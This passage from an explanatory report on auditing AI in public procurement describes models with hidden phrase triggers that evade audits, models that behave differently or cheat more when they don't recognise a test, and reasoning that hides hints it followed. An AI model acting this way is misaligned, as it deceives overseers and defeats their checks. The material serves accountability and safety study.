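Both calculations assume that the favouritism can appear in the files the inspector uses. But the contractor could have trained the model to add points whenever a proposal contains a certain phrase that B will start using next year. If none of the old proposals contains the phrase, the rate of favouritism in the test files is zero, not one in 500, and the inspector will miss it whether they read 300 files or 300,000.

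The name-swap test fails for the same reason. Neither copy contains the phrase, so the model marks both normally, and the test correctly shows that the name alone makes no difference.

Guessing the phrase is impractical without some hint of what it is. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 30 years. Some backdoors may also respond to similar phrases, which would shorten the search, but an inspector can't rely on that.

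The town could have software reword each new proposal before the model marks it. This would break a trigger that depends on exact wording. But it would also change the prose the model is supposed to assess, and it would not stop a trigger based on meaning, such as a mention of a particular bridge.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean test result can also mislead if the model behaves differently in tests than in real work, and models can often tell the two apart. In a study OpenAI published on 3 November 2026, six models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

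All six models in this study heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about heeding warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

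The effect can also go the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The author calls this quick experiment very tentative, and it covered only one environment. If the result holds up, an inspector whose test looked like a test would have seen about a fifth of the cheating.

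Checking whether the model mentions a test is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

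Access to the weights can help here, although it produced modest results in AuditBench. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An inspector could have the model mark the same proposals with and without such an adjustment and see whether the marks change.

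The town can also make realistic tests more easily than most testers can. Newer models detect synthetic data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, but marking a proposal requires no tools, and the town has plenty of genuine proposals. The inspector can send these through the town's own software, with the approved system prompt, so that a test request looks like any other. Name-swapped copies need more care, because a proposal with B's name on the cover and A's address inside looks artificial.

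Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, recommend that testers measure how recognisable their tests are and publish this with the results. They asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Models may recognise tests less often when they aren't asked to. Li and colleagues argue that any safety conclusion drawn from an easily recognised test has to allow that the model might behave differently in real use.

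### What a government may claim after a clean inspection

| Claim | Does a clean inspection support it? |
|---|---|
| "The system contains no hidden instruction." | No, because no set of tests covers every possible trigger |
| "The system treats all firms equally." | Only for the firms and kinds of proposal that the inspector tested |
| "We tested 1,500 randomly chosen proposals and found no favouritism. If one in 500 had shown it, we would have had a 95% chance of finding it." | Yes, if the inspector would recognise favouritism and the model treated the files as real work |
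| "The system in use today is impartial." | Only to the extent that the tests showed, and only if the weights, the prompt and the rest of the system are unchanged |

Only the third claim gives bidders something they can check, though a minister will want to make the first. It should include the date, the model version, the inspector's level of access, and the source of the test files. It should also be worded carefully, because *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that evaluators lack a method for specifying which safety claims still hold when a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

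Sometimes an inspector cannot honestly reach a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A government should allow its inspector to do the same, and publish the refusal.

By a rough calculation, a clean inspection result about halves a town's risk of using a model with a hidden instruction. Suppose that one procurement model in 100 has a hidden instruction, and that an inspection finds 58% of them, as the best tool in AuditBench did, and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. The one in 100 and the 10% are guesses. Out of 1,000 models, ten have a hidden instruction, and the inspection finds about six of them. It also flags 99 clean models. About 895 models pass, including four with a hidden instruction, so the risk for a model that passes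 is roughly one in 200.

This is an improvement, but too small for a town to be sure whether its model contains a hidden instruction. About 105 models fail the inspection and only six of them contain one, so a town whose model fails should examine the training records more closely before canceling the contract.

### Inspecting the model or securing its training

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* allows a direct comparison between questioning a finished model and checking its training data. Questioning found nothing unless the auditors knew who the beneficiary was. The researchers also had an AI monitor rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each set of training data were. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These counts are very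 small, but even one suspicious example gives an investigator a lead.

Suppose a contractor's employee adds 90 bad examples to the town's 3,000 proposals, about 3% of the resulting set. The town can afford to have people or software read every example. But a skilled attacker might write examples that look harmless, and subliminal learning suggests that reading them would not always be enough. The town would therefore do better to select the examples itself and have an independent verifier repeat the fine-tuning.

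The town can't do this for the base model, so there it has to rely on the developer's disclosures and on inspecting the finished model.

Secure training would also not remove the six extra points that past officials gave B, but a careful name-swap test could reveal this favouritism at little cost, because it needs no secret trigger. A town with a limited budget should therefore pay first for control over the fine-tuning data and the training run, and then for sampling and name-swap tests. An open-ended search for a secret trigger in the finished model should come last, because it takes the most hours and a clean result from it proves the least.

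## How can a decision be audited after it is made?

The inspector's tests show how a model tends to mark proposals. But if Firm A challenges the road contract in court, the judge will want to know what happened in one particular evaluation, perhaps a year earlier. How much the judge can learn depends on what the town saved at the time.

### What the record has to contain

A decision record stores the inputs, versions, outputs and human actions needed to reconstruct one decision. It is complete enough if an engineer who has never met the contractor could reconstruct the evaluation from it alone. The table shows an example record for the day the contractor's employee added the line about depots.

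| Item | Entry for the road tender | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input files | The tender rules, the three proposals as submitted, and the text the software extracted from them | Whether anyone swapped a file or hid text in one |
| Model version | The exact dated version, with a fingerprint of the weights if the town can get one | Whether the town had tested this version |
| System prompt | The full text the model received, including the ten extra words | Whether it matches the approved prompt |
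| Retrieved documents | A copy of each firm's file as it stood that day | Whether a file was wrong or out of date |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, and 50 points each for price and proposal | Whether anyone changed them |
| Output | Marks of 26, 34 and 30, the totals, and the reasons the model wrote | Whether the official saw the same figures |
| Official's edits | None | Whether a person changed a mark, and why |
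| Approval | The official's name; opened the ranking at 14:06 and signed at 14:09 | Who signed, and how long they looked |
| Time | Evaluation run at 14:02 | Who was logged in and editing the prompt just before |

The town also needs to save the runs that nobody used. Suppose that under the approved prompt, B wins one run in twenty by luck. An official who runs the evaluation twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing B win at least once, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. The official could then sign that ranking and delete the others, and an auditor who saw only the record of the signed run would find nothing wrong.

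Storing all this is cheap, since a few proposals and a page of instructions take up little space. Confidentiality is harder because the record contains the bidders' trade secrets. The town can't simply publish it, so it has to decide in advance which parts a losing firm, an auditor and a judge may each read.

### Why a second run may give a different answer

If the town sends the same proposals through the system a year later and B gets 31 instead of 34, the difference alone is not evidence of tampering. Much of the variation comes from the model's partly random choice of words. The town can remove most of it by storing the temperature and the random seed, provided the host lets customers set the seed.

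Even with the randomness switched off, rounding can make two runs differ, because computers keep a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A host often processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the processors add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can determine whether the model writes "29" or "30" when the two are almost equally probable.

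Other differences come from changes around the model. The supplier may have retired the version, someone may have edited B's file, or the software may insert the current date into the prompt. The town should therefore store copies of documents rather than links, because a linked file can change. It usually can't store a commercial model's weights, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the same version available for as long as a bidder can sue.

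Some hosts also report the probability the model gave to each possible mark, and these figures are worth saving. If the model originally gave a mark of 34 a probability of 70%, and reruns with the approved prompt almost always produce 29, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This check works best when the model writes the mark before its reasons, because reasons it has already written may make one mark almost certain.

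### A log that reveals tampering

The people who run the system can often edit its records. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible because each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one.

A toy version can use two-digit fingerprints. It adds each firm's mark to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. Suppose the model used the approved prompt and gave firm A 26, B 29 and C 30. The chain starts from zero, so A's entry gives (0 + 26) × 7 = 182 and its fingerprint is 82. B's gives (82 + 29) × 7 = 777, so 77, and C's gives (77 + 30) × 7 = 749, so 49.

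A town employee later changes B's logged mark to 34 to justify an award to B. An auditor who recalculates B's entry gets (82 + 34) × 7 = 812, which has 12 as its last two digits, but finds 77 in the log. If the employee replaces the 77 with 12, recalculating C's entry gives 94, but the log still has 49.

An employee who controls the whole log can correct C's entry as well.

| Entry | Original mark | Original fingerprint | Mark after tampering | Rebuilt fingerprint |
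|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 26 | 82 | 26 | 82 |
| Firm B | 29 | 77 | 34 | 12 |
| Firm C | 30 | 49 | 30 | 94 |

The rebuilt chain has no errors. The only way to detect the change is to compare its last fingerprint, 94, with a copy of the original, 49, that the employee could not reach. Real logs use much longer fingerprints, so in practice nobody can find a different text with the same fingerprint. But the town could still rebuild a real chain the same way.

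The town therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as the national auditor or all three bidders. The bidders are a good choice because A and B want opposite results and are unlikely to agree on a false copy. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the entries, so sending it doesn't expose anyone's bid.

How often the town sends the fingerprint also matters. If it sends one every evening, an employee can rewrite that afternoon's entries until then. The log also can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that nobody left an event out. The software should write the entries automatically, and remote attestation could confirm that the approved logging software was running. AKSHI's assurance that it logs everything Diella does would be much more credible if somebody outside the agency held the fingerprints.

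### Can the model's reasons serve as the town's reasons?

Many legal systems require a public body to give a losing bidder reasons, so that the firm can decide whether to appeal and a court can review the award. A language model can easily write fluent reasons, and a busy official may be tempted to send Firm A whatever explanation the model produced with its marks.

Some systems produce the decision first and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation can't have caused the decision. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. That text influences the answer, because the model uses it as input, but it may leave out other influences.

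Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with an added hint that one option is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In published experiments, models have often followed the hint and justified their answer on other grounds. Similarly, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that a scenario was a test far more often than it said so.

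Quiz questions with planted hints are artificial, and a model's written reasoning is probably more informative on problems it can't solve without writing that reasoning out. But the contractor's line about depots closely resembles a planted hint. The model could follow it, give B five more points and write only about the quality of B's earlier roads.

Defenders of generated reasons can point out that officials also give tidy reasons for preferences they can't explain. Courts rarely try to find out what an official was really thinking. They mostly ask whether the stated reasons are lawful and supported by the evidence. By that standard, an official could use the model's paragraph as a draft, check every statement in it against the proposals, and adopt it as the town's own reasons. The official would catch "strong local experience" during this check, because the tender rules never mention location.

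This is a fair argument for using the text as a justification, but not as evidence of what determined the mark. If A's lawyer suspects an official of favouritism, the lawyer can question the official under oath and look for emails or a relative on B's board. Prompting the model again would only produce more text of uncertain value. It is more useful for an engineer to rerun B's proposal with the saved prompt but without the depot's address. If the mark falls from 34 to 29, the depot added five points, whatever reasons appear in the model's text.

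### When a minister uses a chatbot

Ministers who consult an ordinary chatbot usually leave no record of the decision beyond any chat history in their accounts. Freedom of information law may be the only way for an outsider to see that history.

In January 2025 someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then its secretary of state. DSIT's *Response* (2025) refused the request. The exported history mixed personal and official prompts, and the department considered that it "held" only the official ones. Separating them would cost more than the legal limit of £600, which the department equated with 24 hours of work. It suggested that the requester instead ask for a plain text copy of the prompts and answers from Kyle's official role.

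DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records that a request in those words arrived the same day and succeeded a month later. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) reports that Kyle had asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. But the narrower request left out the full export's attachments and its file of metadata about his use of ChatGPT, which could help an auditor reconstruct a conversation.

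Later requests were less successful. In March 2025 someone asked for the official prompts of four other ministers at the department, including their use of other AI systems. Another DSIT *Response* (2025) confirmed that the department held relevant information but called the request "vexatious", a legal category that includes requests too burdensome to answer. Parts of this refusal seem to have been written for a different request, because it suggests asking for emails with a particular subject line. On the same day, the department published its refusal to release internal emails about a *New Scientist* story on Kyle's logs (DSIT's *Response*, 2025).

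In reply to another request, DSIT said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Both answers could be accurate if those ministers had used a different chatbot, but the public can't tell. According to DSIT's *Response* (2025), a request covering all UK ministers failed because even finding out whether the records existed would exceed the cost limit. The department advised naming a minister, a chatbot and a range of dates, which is hard for someone who doesn't yet know which ministers use which chatbots.

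The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, clarified the rules in May 2026. Under its guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, if staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the answers fall under the law. If the tool keeps old conversations, the public body must search it when a request covers them. The body can't withhold an answer merely because the chatbot got something wrong. The guidance also advises moving official conversations into the body's own records system. The ICO stressed in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that the guidance did not change the law.

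British law covers an official conversation even in a minister's personal account, but only if a copy exists and someone can find it at a reasonable cost. In December 2025 the regulator, the ICO, accepted in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) that the Home Office probably held no information matching a request about ChatGPT use. The Scottish Government likewise released no transcripts because its ministers said they did not use language models for government business. Outsiders have little chance of checking such statements.

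Exemptions can also keep more important documents secret. In June 2026 the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold its evaluation of AI tools it had piloted for processing asylum applications (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The exemptions protect policy still in development and information given in confidence. Both have reasonable grounds, but asylum seekers have a lot at stake in how well those tools work.

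In 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson volunteered that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a "second opinion", such as asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics replied that voters had not elected ChatGPT. His press secretary said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that he used them "more as a sounding board", as Min reported.

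That answers a question about secrecy, but a chatbot used as a sounding board can still influence a decision, and only the prompts and answers would show how. It is unclear whether Swedes could obtain them. The parliamentary ombudsman, JO, has treated an email log as an official document that the public can request, but that case did not concern chatbots. The ombudsman also has no authority over the government or individual ministers. The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, supervises them, as a member pointed out in a written question it published.

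### What state auditors found

State auditors can check algorithms against a set of basic requirements, so they don't need to guess which document to request. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, examined nine algorithms in detail. The government had no such requirements, so the auditors first drew up a set with the help of many public bodies. Six of the nine algorithms failed to meet it, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

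Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. If the town were in that position, it could not say who could have added the line about depots. Two organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the National Office for Identity Data, could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents are likely.

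Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, and the sample included both simple and complex ones. But the audit showed that the standard was achievable, even for decisions that matter a good deal to the people concerned. A system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive met every requirement.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) describes a later, broader survey, in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisation did not know whether they met expectations, in some cases because it had never set a goal. For more than half of the systems, nobody had weighed the opportunities against the risks.

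These answers came from the organisations themselves, which also classify the risk of their own systems. The auditors warned that self-classification gives organisations an incentive to choose "minimal risk" and avoid stricter requirements. The actual situation could therefore be worse. But about two-thirds of the systems mainly improved internal processes and did not directly affect citizens or businesses, so many of the gaps may have done little harm.

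The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has continued to examine individual algorithms. In its review of 2025, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BHO*, it called for improvements to the algorithm that Dutch customs uses for export controls.

### How complete are the public registers?

The Netherlands has had a public register of government algorithms since 2022. Only 5% of the 433 AI systems in the 2024 survey, or about 22, were in it. This low share is less worrying because public bodies do not have to register every AI system, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* noted, and many of the surveyed systems were experiments.

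The register has since grown quickly, from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to the lower house of parliament from the minister responsible. A version of the Algorithm Register with changes from April 2026 lists 1,424. These totals include municipal algorithms and simple decision rules as well as AI, so they are not directly comparable with the 433.

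The registers also don't show which algorithms are missing, because there seems to be no reliable count of those that should be in them. The tax office offers a rare partial count. In 2025 it had identified 84 algorithms in the second of its registration categories and had dealt with 39 of them, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. The Tweede Kamer's official copy shows that the finance ministry's scheme has a further category for exempt algorithms, so even a finished register would probably leave some out.

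In September 2025 the minister decided not to make registration a legal duty for now. He preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check, and asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, still found that smaller public bodies often lagged behind in managing AI, and urged the new cabinet to invest in the register.

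An entry in the register gives general information about a system, such as its purpose, whether it is in use and what impact assessments exist. It doesn't include the marks or prompts from a particular decision. But a complete register would at least let Firm A find out that software marked its proposal. If the firm doesn't know that, it has no reason to ask for the system prompt.

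## Does a human signature keep a person in charge?

If Firm A finds out that software scored its proposal, the town will probably reply that an official approved the result. Governments often give this assurance. Under the Albanian plan, a human signs off on Diella's recommendations at four stages of a tender. In Pennsylvania, Allegheny County uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and stresses that supervisors have "full discretion" over the outcome.

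*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that rely on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines it precisely.

In the road tender, the decision record shows that the official opened the ranking at 14:06 and signed at 14:09. The signature proves that somebody had the power to refuse, but not that they read any of the three proposals.

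### What approval needs to be a real check

An official's approval is a real check only if the official could have withheld it for a good reason. That takes at least five things.

| Condition | What it means in the road tender | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The official can read the three proposals | The official has three minutes |
| Information | The official sees the proposals, the tender rules and the system prompt | The screen shows only a ranking |
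| Competence | The official could mark a road repair proposal unaided | The official has never worked on roads |
| Authority to refuse | The official can change a mark or stop the award | Only a manager can change a mark |
| No penalty for refusing | Refusing costs the official no more than approving | Each changed mark requires a written report, and an approval requires none |

An official who signs 60 files in a 7.5-hour day has 7.5 minutes for each, without a break. If five difficult files take 45 minutes each, the other 55 get about four minutes each. Nobody can read three road repair proposals in four minutes, so for most files the official is in effect approving the summary on the screen.

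An official who wrongly follows the system can say that everyone relied on it, a defense that isn't available to one who wrongly overrules it. Some US agencies add to this imbalance by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Such a rule may stop careless or biased overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system the quickest way to get through cases. A town could offset this by also requiring a short written reason for a random sample of decisions that follow the system.

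### Do officials defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on automated output. Green reviews a long line of research that found it, including among experts. People failed to act because the system gave no alert, or they followed its advice even though other evidence contradicted it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

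Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, ran three experiments on civil servants in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Some heard that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people trusted machines too much, the first group should have followed the prediction more often, but it didn't in any of the three experiments.

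The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a minority that people in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference. This selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, the only one with civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. Friso Selten and colleagues found a similar selective pattern among 124 police officers, who tended to follow a mock algorithm when it confirmed what they already thought.

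The largest of these studies comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes to test their effort and decided how much of a loan to repay to test their trustworthiness. The researchers then trained software to predict the results from each applicant's characteristics. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality.

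Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. About a third had no software, about a third had the fair version, and the rest had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. Without advice, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair version, while the generic version led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

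Yet the professionals did not follow either version closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The discrimination still affected the results, because a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices changes the overall outcome even if most individual choices stay the same.

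A University of Washington hiring experiment comes closer to current AI tools, though the researchers simulated the AI's suggestions to control the bias. They based its severity on their earlier study of three common AI systems. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

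These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a human expert. They found that participants did not, but people who defer equally to both can still approve a bad recommendation. The Joint Research Centre tested whether biased advice changes decisions, and found that it did. In the Washington experiment, the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had no reason to reject the AI's suggestion on merit. The suggestion would probably have had less effect if the AI had favoured somebody plainly worse.

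The most consistent finding is that people check advice hardest when it surprises them. In the road tender, the model learned from the town's own officials to give Firm B six extra points, so a reviewer who shares their habits will think 34 out of 50 looks about right and be less likely to check it. A reviewer who dislikes B might catch the error, but might just as easily mark B down when it deserves to win.

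None of the experiments reproduced the pressures officials face at work, such as a long run of files to sign, a manager waiting for the result, and the risk that a losing bidder will sue. The first two would make real review worse, though the risk of a lawsuit might make it better.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score childcare benefit claims for the likelihood of error or fraud, and staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Dutch nationality was one of the factors, and applicants without it got higher scores.

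Unlike Australia's Robodebt scheme, which removed most human checks, the Dutch system had a civil servant review claims that the model gave a high score. But according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the reviewer wasn't told why a claim had scored high. A reviewer who saw that nationality had raised the score could have objected. Instead, the reviewer knew only that the system had flagged the family as suspicious, which made it harder to assess the file neutrally.

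The authority suspended benefits during its investigations and often treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as fraud. It then made parents repay the whole benefit, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes or their marriages. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The model did not cause all of this. Some of the harshest investigations did not begin with the model, and the demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Many of these families would have suffered even if the model had selected claims at random. The case does show that a human review is worth little when the reviewer lacks information, the second of the five conditions. It also shows that later reviewers can fail, since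 for years the judges did not correct the officials.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU has written human review into law for "high-risk" AI systems. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It requires the provider, the company that supplies a system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
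- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But this rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a wrong match could do the most harm in these areas.

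Of the five conditions, Article 14 covers information and the power to refuse fairly well. Article 26 requires the public body or company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time, but neither article sets a minimum amount of time or protects officials whose managers think they refuse too often.

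The duty concerning automation bias is also modest, since it requires a provider only to enable people to remain aware of the bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed discriminatory advice even after an explicit warning. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this problem between the provider and the body using the system. In the road tender, the contractor could put a warning on the screen and cite it as compliance while the town's managers kept assigning 60 files a day.

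Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the law lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The high-risk list includes decisions on public benefits, so Article 14 would probably cover a system like the Dutch risk model. The list does not include public procurement, so the article probably would not cover the road tender, or Diella's planned role in tenders if Albania joined the EU.

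### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green argues that rules like these do harm when the review they rely on doesn't work. His first point is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They reject good advice and accept bad advice, and explanations can increase their trust even in mistaken recommendations. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. They have also been harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score.

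Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a dubious algorithm look safe enough to adopt. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, so it required a written list of warnings and insisted that judges use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and raises all the doubts the court had set aside if it does.

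A government can promote an algorithm as objective and still point to human review when challenged. Austria's employment service said its algorithm for sorting job seekers was objective and precise. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm at all, include evidence that the planned human review works, and publish this justification for public approval before using the system. He argues that the agency should improve or drop an algorithm that officials must constantly correct.

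Green's criticism of the assurance is persuasive, but his evidence comes mostly from risk scores and simple predictions. A reviewer can't check a defendant's risk score of 7 out of 10, because the behaviour it predicts hasn't happened yet. Much of what a procurement system produces is easier to check. For example, a reviewer can see whether a reason it gives has any basis in the tender rules. But judging whether a proposal deserves 34 points or 29 is much closer to the problem Green describes.

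A government that took Green's argument too far, hearing only that human review fails, might remove the reviewers and keep the algorithm. Green explicitly rejects this, and the Dutch case suggests why. Reviewers who lacked information did little good there, but families would have been even worse off with no one to write to.

### How to show that review works

Defenders of human review can point to cases where it helped. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny County tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. He also reports that people use advice better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) compared people who always received an algorithm's advice with people who received it only at selected moments, mainly when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than they were. The second group predicted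 more accurately. The first group responded weakly to the advice and often missed the cases where it would have helped most.

The town could use the first of these ideas by having the official mark one tender in ten before seeing the model's marks. If the official repeatedly gave B's proposals 28 points where the model gave 34, there would be reason to investigate. The official should come from outside the group whose past marks trained the model. Marking tenders separately takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save, so doing it for every tender would defeat much of the purpose.

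Green's strongest reply, an old observation about automation, is that agencies adopt a system because it outperforms their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. That task is harder than the original job. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, so a government shouldn't assume that its reviewers are among those who catch the mistakes. It can measure whether they do in three ways, each weak on its own.

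The override rate is the share of recommendations that officials change. European data protection guidance treats a decision as automated if humans hardly ever disagree with the system, and a rate near zero over thousands of files is suspicious. But a higher rate doesn't show that officials are catching errors. Suppose the system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an official overrides 50 of the 1,000 at random. On average, only two or three of the overridden recommendations will be wrong. The official leaves about 47 errors in place and adds about 47 new ones, which makes roughly 95 wrong decisions instead of 50.

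A supervisor can measure the quality of the review directly by secretly inserting files with known errors and counting how many the official catches. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. If the official catches 14 of 20 inserted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

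The seeded files should include expired certificates and also subtler mistakes, such as a mark that rewards a depot the rules don't mention. The supervisor also has to count how many correct files the official rejects, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error. Someone must remove the seeded files before they affect a real award.

Time per file is the easiest measure to collect, since the software can log it. A very short time can show that an official did not read the file, as when someone signs after three minutes and the file contains three proposals. A long time doesn't show that the official did read it, because the file may have been open while they were doing something else.

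Gaudeul and colleagues' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the final decisions as well as the software. In interviews, participants complained that they never learned whether their choices were right and had no guidance on when to override the software. Most also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and feedback will not fix that if the employer, or a minister, wants Firm B to win.

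### Who takes the blame?

When a system fails, the reviewer is usually the easiest person to find and blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

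One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident but kept the reactor running. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators did make serious mistakes, but they were relying on misleading instruments that others had designed.

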